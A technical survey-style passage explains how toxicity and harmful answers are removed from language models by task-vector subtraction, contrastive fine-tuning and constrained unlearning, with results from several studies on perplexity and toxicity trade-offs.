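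After 3,000 training steps on these passages, at the higher of two learning rates, toxicity probability fell from 0.58 to 0.29 in LLaMA2-7B and from 0.78 to 0.28 in OPT-6.7B. The prompts came from ToxiGen and concerned the same kinds of groups as the hate speech. Plain subtraction, with a toxic vector trained separately for each model, left LLaMA2-7B at 0.58 and lowered OPT-6.7B to 0.58. UniDetox also reduced LLaMA2-7B's MMLU accuracy from 42% to 36%. The results support the idea that the passages carry a useful training signal, but they also show that training on them for thousands of steps is not equivalent to subtracting a vector once.

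(A reader who checks the derivation will find the sign reversed in the last line of the paper's appendix. The version in the main text is correct.)

### When the straight-line approximation fails

The error in a first-order approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling λ about quadruples it. A small λ does not remove all of the error, because the argument also uses the approximation for the whole move from the base model to the toxic copy. That distance depends on how long and how hard the developer trained the toxic copy, so heavy fine-tuning can make the formula unreliable at any λ. Small errors can also add up over long texts, since the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens.

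Even where the approximation holds, it doesn't guarantee sensible output. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making some texts less likely makes others more likely, and those might be polite sentences or nonsense.

A developer can check whether the approximation still holds by measuring the log-probability of held-out toxic sentences at λ and at λ/2. If it does, the change at λ should be about twice the change at λ/2. Ordinary sentences need the same check, because a sudden fall in their probability is a sign that the edit has gone too far.

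Another option is linearised fine-tuning, which makes the approximation exact by design. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes it as a way to get cleaner task vectors. The developer replaces the model with its first-order approximation around the base weights and trains that instead, so the raw outputs change in exact proportion to the change in the weights. This proportionality is no longer guaranteed if the developer applies the resulting vector to the ordinary model.

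### Choosing the toxic and clean text

The contrastive vector contains every consistent difference between the two training sets, whether or not it concerns toxicity. If the toxic set comes from political forums and the clean set from recipe sites, c is partly a vector for politics minus recipes, and subtracting it makes the model worse at discussing politics. If most of the hate speech mentions Muslims or gay people and the clean text rarely does, the edited model may simply mention those groups less. The toxicity score would fall in both cases, but perplexity on non-toxic writing about politics or those groups would probably rise.

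Toxic and non-toxic training sets with equal numbers of examples can still differ in other ways. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) fine-tuned toxic and non-toxic copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to compare their internal states. The researchers combined three datasets and randomly discarded examples from the larger class until the classes were equal in size, but they did not match the examples by topic or length. They also counted some answers as toxic simply because human raters had preferred another answer. A contrastive vector built from those two copies would therefore partly represent the difference between good and bad answers.

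It is better to use matched pairs of texts that share a prompt or subject, have about the same length, and differ mainly in whether they are abusive. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) uses such pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, though it compares internal states rather than fine-tuned weights. Subtracting one sentence's internal state from the other's left some information about common words, so the researchers filtered out the average non-toxic state before editing. This suggests that pairing reduces unwanted differences but doesn't eliminate them.

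The two halves of a pair can also differ in ways other than toxicity. If people wrote the toxic comments and a chatbot rewrote them politely, c will include the difference between human and chatbot prose, and the edited model may start to sound like the chatbot. Having the same writer, human or machine, produce both halves avoids this.

### Training the two copies

Subtracting one set of weights from another makes sense only if each position in one set corresponds to the same position in the other. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a shared base model and a shared architecture as necessary conditions. For the same reason, a developer can't subtract a vector made from one model family from a model in another, even if fine-tuning changes their behaviour in similar ways. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared six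 models that match images with text but whose weights don't correspond in this way. The shifts in how they matched images to prompts were more alike for different models trained on the same task (average cosine similarity 0.47) than for one model trained on different tasks (0.23).

The two copies also need the same number of training steps, learning rate and batch size. In the three-weight example, suppose the clean copy had trained for half as long, so its first weight reached only 1.2. The shared change would no longer cancel, c would have 0.2 in its first position, and the edit would lower that weight from 1.0 to 0.9. A large difference in length between τ_toxic and τ_clean may mean that the training settings didn't match, though it can also arise because one set of text was harder to learn.

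Some of c will be noise, because training involves chance. To estimate how much, a developer can train two clean copies on the same text in different random orders and subtract one's weights from the other's. The resulting vector is all noise. If it is nearly as long as c, much of c is probably noise, and averaging the vectors from several runs would reduce it.

Full fine-tuning of large models is expensive, so many developers train low-rank adapters instead. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product BA. Zhang and colleagues negate this change by reversing the sign of B only, because reversing the signs of both matrices would have no effect, since (−B)(−A) = BA.

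A contrastive vector is the difference between two products, B_toxic A_toxic − B_clean A_clean. Subtracting the matrices before multiplying gives a different answer. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, the toxic adapter might have B = 2 and A = 3, and the clean one B = 1 and A = 4. The products are 6 and 4, so the correct difference is 2. Subtracting first gives (2 − 1) × (3 − 4) = −1, which has the wrong sign, so an edit meant to reduce toxicity could increase it. Zhang and colleagues' rule combines the matrices before multiplying, which leaves unwanted cross terms. They start both adapters from the same random A, which should keep those terms small if A changes little in training. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing each product first.

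Adding c to the clean copy catches most such mistakes. The result should reproduce the toxic copy's outputs, apart from rounding error, because θ_clean + c = θ_toxic.

Adapters also limit which weights the edit can change. Zhang and colleagues put theirs only in the query and value matrices of the attention layers, so subtracting their vectors leaves every other weight unchanged. If the toxic behaviour depends mainly on other parts of the model, the subtraction can affect it only indirectly.

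### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, toxicity hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model stops producing sensible text. No value is right for all models. Lu and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 0.20 for the best λ for plain subtraction, and also recorded what happened to perplexity when they used 0.14 everywhere:

| Model | Original perplexity | Chosen λ | Perplexity at λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
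| OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 0.14 | 25.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.7 | 0.09 | 275.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.6 | 0.04 | 72.8 |

The same setting left OPT's output usable but ruined Falcon's. One would expect such abrupt degradation when an edit goes beyond the range where the linear approximation holds, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

These perplexities measure how predictable the generated text is to another model, LLaMA2-7B. They catch gibberish but can miss repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. So Hu and colleagues also counted repeated four-word sequences and rejected models whose output had too many.

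Values of λ from different studies are hard to compare, because λ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the training. Twice as much fine-tuning may produce a vector about twice as long, so half the λ would give the same edit. Reporting the length of λc relative to the length of θ_base would make studies easier to compare.

Developers usually choose λ on validation prompts that they keep separate from both the training text and the final test. Choosing it on the test prompts makes the result look better than it is, and choosing it for low toxicity alone favours values that break the model. It is safer to first limit how much ability the model may lose, then pick the λ with the lowest toxicity within that limit. The limit matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues based theirs on the perplexity of models edited with UniDetox, not on that of the unedited model. The λ they chose for Falcon-7B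 was too large by most standards, tripling perplexity from 10.7 to 32.7 and lowering MMLU accuracy from 39% to 30%.

The toxic and clean vectors can also have separate scaling factors. Ilharco and colleagues used two factors in their sentiment analogies because scaling one vector more than the other improved accuracy. The drawback for toxicity is that the part the two vectors share cancels only when the factors are equal. In the three-weight example, subtracting 0.5 τ_toxic and adding 0.25 τ_clean lowers the first weight from 1.0 to 0.9.

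### Style Arithmetic

The closest published example of the whole procedure concerns writing style. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pairs of models on the same instructions with contrasting answers, and took the difference in weights as a "style vector". One of their five styles was politeness, for which they contrasted polite answers with rude ones. The pairs were well matched because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers and both models started from Qwen2.5-3B. An earlier paper, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024), also fine-tuned models at opposite ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. It studied mixtures between the two ends, while Wang and colleagues also went beyond them.

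They first moved along the line between the polite and rude copies, and up to half its length past each end. A politeness classifier's scores changed fairly steadily with λ, and answer quality, as judged by another language model, did not suddenly collapse. But politeness changed less linearly than any of the other four styles.

Wang and colleagues then added the same vector to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a separately trained chat model. This is closer to what a developer would do to detoxify an existing model. For each unit of λ, the politeness score changed about 69% as much as it had between the two fine-tuned copies. The figure was 35% for sentiment and 123% for length. They suggest that some styles transferred less well because the chat model was already closer to the target style, which left less room for change. They also found that the styles were not independent, since changing the length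 of answers, for example, also changed the complexity of their sentences.

The experiments show that the difference between two matched fine-tunes can transfer a writing style from one model to another, but they are weaker evidence about toxicity. The politeness tests on the chat model used positive values of λ, which made it ruder, and a vector that adds rudeness well may not remove it as well when subtracted. The classifier also scored politeness rather than abuse, so it could miss demeaning sentences that are politely worded.

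## How much subtraction reduces toxicity, and what else it changes

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues tested their toxic vector, made from Civil Comments posts with a toxicity score above 0.8, on GPT-2 Large. They sampled 1,000 continuations from the edited model and from each comparison model, and scored them with Detoxify. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 to check for damage.

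| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on clean comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had the same length as the toxic vector in every layer but changed nothing, so the improvement came from the direction of the edit and not just its size. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make toxic comments less likely, was run with no limit on the damage and eliminated toxic output by destroying the model.

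The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The increase from 16.4 to 16.9 reflects that limit, so it is little evidence of how harmful subtraction is. The result is best read as the amount of toxicity that subtraction removed for a fixed loss of fluency.

The toxicity figures rest on few toxic outputs: 48 from the unedited model, 8 after subtraction and 18 after clean fine-tuning. The fall from 48 to 8 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 18 and 8 is only borderline significant. All 1,000 continuations also followed the same opening, "I don't care if this is controversial". Other prompts gave similar results, though a lot of toxicity remained on the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts.

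Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8%, compared with 4.2% for a random vector. In GPT-2 Small, they fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for a random vector. With 1,000 samples each, chance could easily explain the difference between 2.5% and 3.2%, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the toxic direction mattered in the smallest model.

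Ilharco and colleagues also noticed in their image experiments that subtraction worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had improved the model a lot. They suggest that when a model is already good at a task, fine-tuning gives a less clear direction to reverse. GPT-2 Large had plenty of room to become more toxic, since toxic fine-tuning raised its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. A model that is already very toxic may be harder to edit this way.

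### Harmful answers that survive plain subtraction

In later work with larger models, *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) found that plain subtraction, with no clean copy to compare against, left much of the unwanted behaviour in place. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers to harmful questions, subtracted the task vector, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each of the models' answers was harmful. Harmful behaviour here is broader than toxic output, because it includes giving dangerous advice in polite language.

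In LLaMA2-7B, plain subtraction lowered the share of harmful answers from 57% to 35% on forget-set questions, and from 55% to 39% on new ones. Perplexity on ordinary prompts rose from 20 to 72, so a stronger edit would probably have reduced fluency even further. LLaMA2-13B lost less fluency, but 37% of its answers to forget-set questions were still harmful.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), keeps the subtraction but changes how the harmful copy is trained. It combines three objectives:

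1. The copy learns to give the harmful answer to each harmful question.
2. It also learns to give harmful answers that belong to other questions.
3. On ordinary prompts, it learns to differ from the original model. Subtracting the vector should then push the edited model back towards the original on those prompts.

With all three objectives, LLaMA2-7B gave harmful answers to 3% of the forget-set questions and 3.5% of the new questions, with a perplexity of 25 on ordinary prompts. Most of the improvement came from the mismatched answers. Without them, the model gave harmful answers to 28.5% of the forget-set questions. Without the third objective, that rate was 5.5% and perplexity was 30.

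One plausible explanation is that matched pairs mainly teach the copy how to answer particular questions, while mismatched pairs teach it to be harmful whatever the question. That general tendency is closer to what someone editing the model wants to reverse. For toxicity, this suggests training the toxic copy on abuse in many contexts, including ones where the abuse makes little sense.

SKU changed ordinary answers more than its perplexity suggests. Liu and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare answers with the original model's. The unedited LLaMA2-7B scored 0.85, and the SKU model scored −1.21, only slightly better than the −1.34 for plain subtraction. The SKU model was still fluent but often gave different answers. The study did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. SKU's low share of harmful answers therefore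 shows only that it suppressed them under direct questioning, and the model may have kept its harmful knowledge.

### Why similar abilities suffer most

The first-order approximation from the previous section helps explain the side effects. Subtracting a task vector τ_A changes the log-probability of a text x by about −λ τ_A · g(x), where g(x) is the gradient for that text. Now suppose x belongs to a different task, B. Fine-tuning on B moves the weights roughly along the average gradient of B's texts, so τ_B points in about that direction. The effect of the edit on task B is therefore roughly proportional to

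−λ τ_A · τ_B

If the two task vectors are at right angles, their dot product is zero and subtracting A doesn't affect B. If they point in similar directions, adding A would improve B, so subtracting A makes B worse.

Most task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. When Ilharco and colleagues compared vectors for image tasks, the main exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

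*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of damage in language models. The researchers used TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors. They trained a vector on a few of those authors and subtracted it from small Llama 3.2 chat models. The edited models still did well on questions about real authors and world facts, but also forgot many of the invented authors they were supposed to remember.

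Cai and colleagues measured how much of a stored answer a model could complete word for word, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the authors that the 1-billion-weight model should have kept, the score fell sharply, from 0.74 to 0.21, averaged over three sizes of forget set. A model that had never seen the unwanted authors scored 0.75. In one test, most of the 30 weights with the largest edits had moved in a direction that made the model worse on the authors it should have kept.

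These results are about facts, but the same reasoning should apply to toxicity. The writing most similar to abusive comments includes angry but civil comments, jokes between friends, and posts that quote a slur to object to it. Wikipedia articles are much less similar, so the small rise in WikiText-103 perplexity in the 2022 experiment probably understates the damage to informal writing. Measuring perplexity on held-out clean comments from the same website would be a better test.

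### Choosing which weights to edit

One response is to subtract less from the weights that matter for other abilities. Cai and colleagues multiply each entry of the task vector by its own factor:

w = |g_forget| / (|g_forget| + |g_retain|)

Here g_forget measures how strongly the model's error on the forget set depends on that weight, and g_retain measures this for the retain set. Values of 3 and 1 give a factor of 0.75, which keeps most of the edit, while values of 1 and 3 give 0.25. A second version squares both values first, which changes these factors to 0.9 and 0.1 and separates the weights more sharply.

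On the 1-billion-weight model, the first version raised the score for the authors to be kept from 0.21 to 0.38, and the second raised it to 0.41. Memory of the unwanted authors stayed low, at 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.06 for plain subtraction. Despite this improvement, the edited models had still lost nearly half of what they should have kept. One reason may be that the formula uses only the size of each gradient, so it shrinks an edit to an important weight even when the edit would have helped the retained ability.

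Cai and colleagues did not test toxicity. Their method could easily be adapted by using toxic comments as the forget set and matched clean comments as the retain set. But a weight that helps the model write informal English may matter equally for both sets. Its factor would then be about 0.5, and half of the unwanted edit would remain. A contrastive vector could cancel that edit completely.

To choose which weights to change, Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, fine-tune 10 to 30 copies of a model on the same forget set with different settings, such as learning rates, and calculate a task vector for each. If a weight went up in every copy or down in every copy, they keep the average change. Otherwise they set the change to zero. They then subtract the remaining entries, only 5–10% of the total, from the model's weights.

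Agreement on this scale is unlikely to be chance. If the signs were random and independent, ten copies would agree on only about 0.2% of the weights. The method also addresses sensitivity to fine-tuning settings, which alone could change accuracy on the forget set by up to 15 percentage points. The developer has to search for λ only once, not separately for every copy.

Kim and colleagues tested only image models. For toxicity, sign agreement should remove much of the noise from training, but it can't separate abuse from the style of the comments. Every copy learns both from the same text, so the signs will agree for both. The method would therefore work better alongside a clean comparison copy than in place of one. A developer could train several pairs of toxic and clean copies and keep only the entries of the contrastive vector whose signs agree across pairs.

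### Removing directions shared with other fine-tunes

The method in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* removes what the toxic vector shares with vectors from unrelated fine-tunes. It works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Take the change that each fine-tune made to the matrix, and find the set of output directions that the change can affect. A standard tool, singular value decomposition, gives these directions as the columns of a matrix U.
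2. For each fine-tune, form the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies along those directions and removes the rest.
3. Multiply the projections of two fine-tunes together. A direction that both can affect passes through almost unchanged, while a direction that only one can affect shrinks or disappears.
4. Count a direction as shared if at least 85% of it survives. For two fine-tunes, this means that their closest matching directions are within about 23 degrees of each other.
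5. Remove the shared directions from the toxic change, and subtract only what remains from the model.

Suppose a layer has three output directions. The toxic fine-tune affects the first and second, and a physics fine-tune affects the first and third. Only the first survives both projections, so it counts as shared, and the edit uses only the second. The method works only if each fine-tune affects a limited number of directions. If the physics fine-tune changed all three, its projection would remove nothing, and the whole toxic vector would count as shared.

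The researchers trained toxic copies of LLaMA-2-7B on two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column of the table gives the average score on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering.

| LLaMA-2-7B | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
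| Shared directions removed first | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

(The last row has two averages because each toxic dataset gave a separate vector.)

The paper reports 47% less toxicity on ToxiGen, but the fall from 79.1 to 32.1 is 47 percentage points, or about 59% of the original level. Plain subtraction barely helped on ToxiGen but cut toxicity by two-thirds on RealToxicityPrompts, so it can still work on larger models. ToxiGen contains more implicit hate, and the unedited model was already very toxic on it. The difference fits Ilharco and colleagues' suggestion that a strong existing behaviour is harder to reverse.

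The average combines uneven losses. Plain subtraction lowered the reasoning score from 39.0 to 30.1, while removing the shared directions kept it at 37.8 with the ToxiGen vector and 36.3 with the other. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, still fell from 41.7 to between 39 and 40. The mathematics score hardly changed under any of the edits, but the unedited model had answered only 15% of those questions correctly, so the score had little room to fall.

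The paper took its baseline results from an earlier study, so the plain vector may have come from a different toxic fine-tune, which may explain some of the improvement. The toxic training text and the test prompts also came from the same datasets, which makes the test easier than one with new kinds of abuse.

The choice of comparison models also affected ability, which held up best with the whole collection and worst with only two chat models. A direction can count as shared only if a model in the collection also uses it. Physics and clinical notes have little in common with angry comments, so comparing against fine-tunes on such subjects probably leaves much of the comment style in the "toxic" part. Training a clean copy on matched comments is a more direct way to find that style.

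### Adding a clean fine-tune

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence on whether a clean copy helps, in *Ethos*. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, on about 23,000 toxic comments and an equal number of clean ones from Civil Comments. Their simpler edit, the direct subtraction that Hu and colleagues had tried first, adds the clean vector and subtracts λ times the toxic one. With λ = 0.6, the value they used, this equals a contrastive edit of strength 0.6 plus 0.4 times the clean vector.

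The full Ethos method also filters the toxic vector. It uses singular value decomposition to break each weight matrix of the clean copy into principal components, which are input and output directions ranked by strength. It then rewrites the toxic change using those directions and discards every entry smaller than 3% of the largest. This is meant to remove general knowledge from the vector. The model already has plenty of that knowledge, so fine-tuning should change it only slightly, while toxic training should produce large changes.

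| OPT-1.3B, λ = 0.6 | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Clean vector added, no filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Ethos (clean vector and filter) | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| Filter only, no clean vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |

Adding the clean vector removed nearly all of the extra perplexity without raising the share of toxic outputs. The filter made little difference, and without the clean vector it did not help at all. When Gao and colleagues tried to make GPT-Neo models forget memorised text, they had no clean dataset, and Ethos again did about as well as plain subtraction.

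The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain subtraction, because its perplexity rose sharply once λ passed 0.5. A slightly smaller λ would have preserved more fluency but removed less toxicity, so comparing the methods at equal toxicity would be better. The table also lacks a model with only the clean vector added. Clean fine-tuning alone cut toxic outputs by more than half in the 2022 experiment on GPT-2 Large, so it may account for part of the result here.

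Gao and colleagues also tested Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used ordinary instruction data as the clean set and subtracted a vector derived from toxic instruction data. On 200 prompts, half of them toxic, the number of toxic answers fell from 21 to 12 without the filter and to 10 with it, at λ = 0.5. Scores on five tests of general ability stayed about the same, but about half of the toxic answers remained. The difference of two answers is too small to show that the filter helps.

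Xie and colleagues later tested Ext-Sub, Hu and colleagues' row-by-row alternative to direct subtraction, on the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct. On challenging prompts, Ext-Sub cut the toxic share from 37% to 8% and raised perplexity from 7.2 to 7.9. Subtracting an ordinary toxic adapter cut the toxic share about as much, to 9%, but raised perplexity to 10.4.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless call the method unstable, and it did worse on other tasks. When they used it to remove coding ability, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 55%. Ordinary subtraction left it at 65%. They argue that adding a clean "expert" to a toxic "anti-expert" is too simple a way to find the abilities the two share.

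They also report that the adapters for forgetting and retaining hardly overlap, with an average similarity of 0.048 for toxicity. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their formula gives only 0.35 for two identical sets of eight directions, the number they compared, so the overlap was about 14% of the maximum. That is still small, and it suggests that a clean copy can cancel only a modest part of a toxic vector unless the two training sets match closely.

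### Using toxic text that the model wrote

Another way to keep unrelated material out of the toxic vector is to change the training text. In Reveal and Release, Xie and colleagues ask the model to write the toxic examples. A search procedure looks for instructions that produce varied, highly toxic text. One instruction it found was to generate a response that is toxic and insulting. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the process produced about 89,000 examples, which the researchers used to train a toxic adapter.

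The source of the training text affected how much editing raised perplexity. Separate adapters were trained on different texts, and λ was adjusted until the edited models had similar toxicity scores, between 0.32 and 0.34. Perplexity rose from 7.2 before editing to 10.4 with the original human-written text from RealToxicityPrompts, but only to 7.8 with the model's own continuations of the same prompts.

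Xie and colleagues suggest that text a model writes itself matches what the model has already learned. Fine-tuning on such text changes the model's vocabulary and style less, so more of the task vector should relate to toxicity. However, instructions may not elicit every kind of abuse the model can write, especially if earlier safety training makes it refuse, and subtraction would then miss the kinds that were not elicited.

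The full method alternates between subtracting toxicity and restoring ability:

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Toxic share on challenging prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.5% | 7.2 |
| Toxic adapter subtracted | 4.8% | 7.8 |
| Retain adapter added | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| Second toxic adapter subtracted | 4.8% | 7.6 |

The reported decimals make the differences between the better methods look more certain than they are. Every toxic share that Xie and colleagues report for challenging prompts is a multiple of 1/104, which suggests that the shares come from only 104 cases. If so, the final result is 5 toxic cases, compared with 8 for Ext-Sub, a difference that chance could explain.

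In the third row, training on the retain set improved the model's fluency but also brought back some toxic output. The second subtraction lowered the toxic share again but reversed most of the fluency gain. Together, the two rounds left the toxic share where it was after the first subtraction and improved perplexity only from 7.8 to 7.6.

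## Constrained unlearning with a limit on lost ability

A developer who subtracts a task vector changes the weights once and then checks what the edit cost. Unlearning by further training takes many small steps, so the developer could check the cost along the way and adjust. Most methods don't do this. They minimise the weighted sum L_forget + λ · L_retain, with the same λ from start to finish. (This λ is the weight on the retain loss, not the strength of a subtraction as in the sections on task vectors.)

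A toy model shows why it is hard to predict from a fixed λ how much ability a model will lose. Suppose training moves the model a distance d from its original weights. The retain loss rises from 2.00 to 2.00 + d², and the forget loss falls by k·d, where k measures how easily the model forgets. The weighted sum is smallest at d = k/(2λ). With λ = 1 and k = 0.4, the retain loss ends at 2.04, which is hardly noticeable. With λ = 1 and k = 2, it ends at 3.00, and perplexity on the retain set rises from 7.4 to 20. The value of k depends on the model, the forget set and the loss function, and the developer doesn't know it in advance.

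In real training, the balance also shifts from step to step. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to forget a set of news articles, with λ = 1. The gradients of the two losses conflicted for most of the run, and the training steps kept switching between favouring forgetting and retention. Setting λ to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 gave the same pattern.

### Setting the limit directly

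Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, replace the weight with a limit:

minimise L_forget subject to L_retain ≤ ε

where ε = (1 + α) × the original model's retain loss. If the original loss is 2.00 and α is 0.05, then ε = 2.10. Perplexity is exp(loss), so this lets perplexity on the retain set rise by about 10.5%. The same α is more permissive on text that the model finds harder. Starting from a loss of 3.00, it allows a rise of 16%.

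In the toy model, a limit of 2.10 stops training at d = 0.32 whether k is 0.4 or 2. A weighted sum would need λ = 0.63 to stop there in the first case and λ = 3.2 in the second. The constrained method has to find the right weight during training, and it does so with a Lagrangian:

𝓛(θ, λ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · (L_retain(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Take some fixed weights θ and ask how large this expression can get as λ varies. If the retain loss is over the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes the expression as large as one likes. If the retain loss is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the best choice is λ = 0 and the expression equals the forget loss. Minimising this worst case over θ therefore gives exactly the constrained problem:

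min over θ of (max over λ ≥ 0 of 𝓛(θ, λ))

A computer can't use this form directly, because the inner maximum is infinite for any model over the limit. Entesari and colleagues swap the order and solve

max over λ ≥ 0 of (min over θ of 𝓛(θ, λ))

which is called the dual problem. Its solution can never exceed that of the constrained problem. The two are equal if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and at least one model is strictly within the limit. The original model always is, as long as α is above zero. Convexity is the difficulty. It can hold when one treats the model's outputs as free to take any values, but it fails for the weights of a neural network. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that large models are flexible enough for the two solutions to be close. The theory therefore motivates the algorithm without proving that it will find the best model within the limit.

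### The algorithm, step by step

The method, Primal-Dual Unlearning (PDU), works as follows:

1. Start with the original weights and an initial λ.
2. Draw a small batch of forget examples and a small batch of retain examples, and compute the two losses on them.
3. Move the weights a small step against the gradient ∇L_forget + λ∇L_retain. (ε is a constant, so it doesn't affect this step.)
4. During the first few passes through the data, the warm start, return to step 2 and leave λ alone.
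5. After the warm start, replace λ with max(0, λ + η(L_retain − ε)), where η is a step size. Then return to step 2.
6. Stop after a fixed number of passes.

Step 3 is identical to a step on the weighted sum, so the only new part of the method is that λ changes. Standard dual ascent would train the model to completion for each value of λ, which takes far too much compute. The warm start does roughly this once, for the initial λ, and training then alternates between updating the weights and updating λ. The warm start does not enforce the limit.

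Suppose the limit on the retain loss is ε = 2.10, the weight on that loss is λ = 1, and the step size for updating λ is η = 10. If the retain loss on the next batch is 2.30, it is 0.20 over the limit, so λ rises to 1 + 10 × 0.20 = 3.0 and the next steps give three times as much weight to retained ability. If the loss then falls to 2.05, λ drops to 3.0 + 10 × (−0.05) = 2.5. If the loss stayed at 2.05, λ would reach zero after five more updates, and training would then optimize only for forgetting until the retain loss exceeded the limit again.

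This can produce a cycle. When Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) reran PDU in *BLADE*, its retain loss kept oscillating. In their method, λ falls only a tenth as fast as it rises. In the example above, it would drop from 3.0 to 2.95 instead of 2.5, so the protection stays in place after a violation. They also repair damage with three training steps on retain data before each forgetting step.

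PDU takes only slightly longer than a weighted sum with a fixed weight. In the reported runs on news articles, PDU took 106 minutes and the weighted sum took 103. But the loss in step 5 comes from one small batch, so λ also depends on which texts are in that batch, and the model may be slightly over the limit after the last step. A developer should therefore measure the loss on the whole retain set at the end.

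### Flattening the output

Besides the limit on lost ability, the developer needs a forget loss. The obvious choice is to reverse ordinary training by raising the cross-entropy, −log p, on the forget set. This method, called gradient ascent, made GPT-2 Large unusable in the 2022 task-vector experiment.

The loss, −log p, has no upper bound, so training can keep increasing it without any practical benefit. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to the loss, and lowering it from 0.01% to 0.0001% adds another 4.6, although the second change makes no practical difference. The gradient also stays large. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the gradient of −log p with respect to the token's own logit has size 1 − p. This shrinks toward zero in normal training, where p approaches 1, but stays close to its maximum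 in reversed training, where p approaches 0. Reversed training therefore keeps lowering the token's logit long after the text has become extremely unlikely.

Entesari and colleagues aim instead for a state of complete uncertainty, where every token is equally likely. For each position in a forget text, their loss is

(largest logit − average logit)²

averaged over positions. They call this logit-margin flattening. With a vocabulary of four tokens and logits of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the average is 2, the margin is 4 and the loss is 16. The top token has a probability of 98%. If training changes the logits to 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the loss falls to 1 and the top token's probability to 55%. At 2, 2, 2 and 2, the loss is zero and each token has a probability of 25%.

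The margin also limits how confident the model can be. If it is at most δ and the vocabulary has V tokens, then no token's probability can exceed

1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−δV/(V − 1)))

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a margin of 10 caps each token's probability at about 15%, and a margin of 5 caps it at about 0.1%.

Maximising entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, has the same goal, but its gradient becomes tiny as the output flattens, because near that point it is divided by roughly the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entesari and colleagues' gradient also shrinks to zero, but only in proportion to the margin, which is enough for training to keep making progress. They describe it as non-vanishing.

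### Results on invented authors and news articles

In the main tests, the model had to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. "Utility" combines measures of performance on the remaining authors and on real-world questions. "Forget success" combines three measures of how far the model has lost the right answers. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Utility before | Utility after PDU | Forget success after PDU | Forget success of a retrained model |
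|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Of the six methods compared, PDU had the highest forget success on all four models, with little or no loss of utility. The other methods all used a fixed weight of 1, so some might have done better with tuning.

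PDU also went well past the retrained model on three of the four. Entesari and colleagues themselves warn against this, arguing that pushing the forget loss below the retrained level is over-forgetting and makes the material easier to relearn. PDU also changed how the models wrote. A language model acting as judge rated the 3-billion-weight Llama's fluency 9.8 out of 10 before unlearning and 7.8 afterwards, a drop the researchers attribute to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

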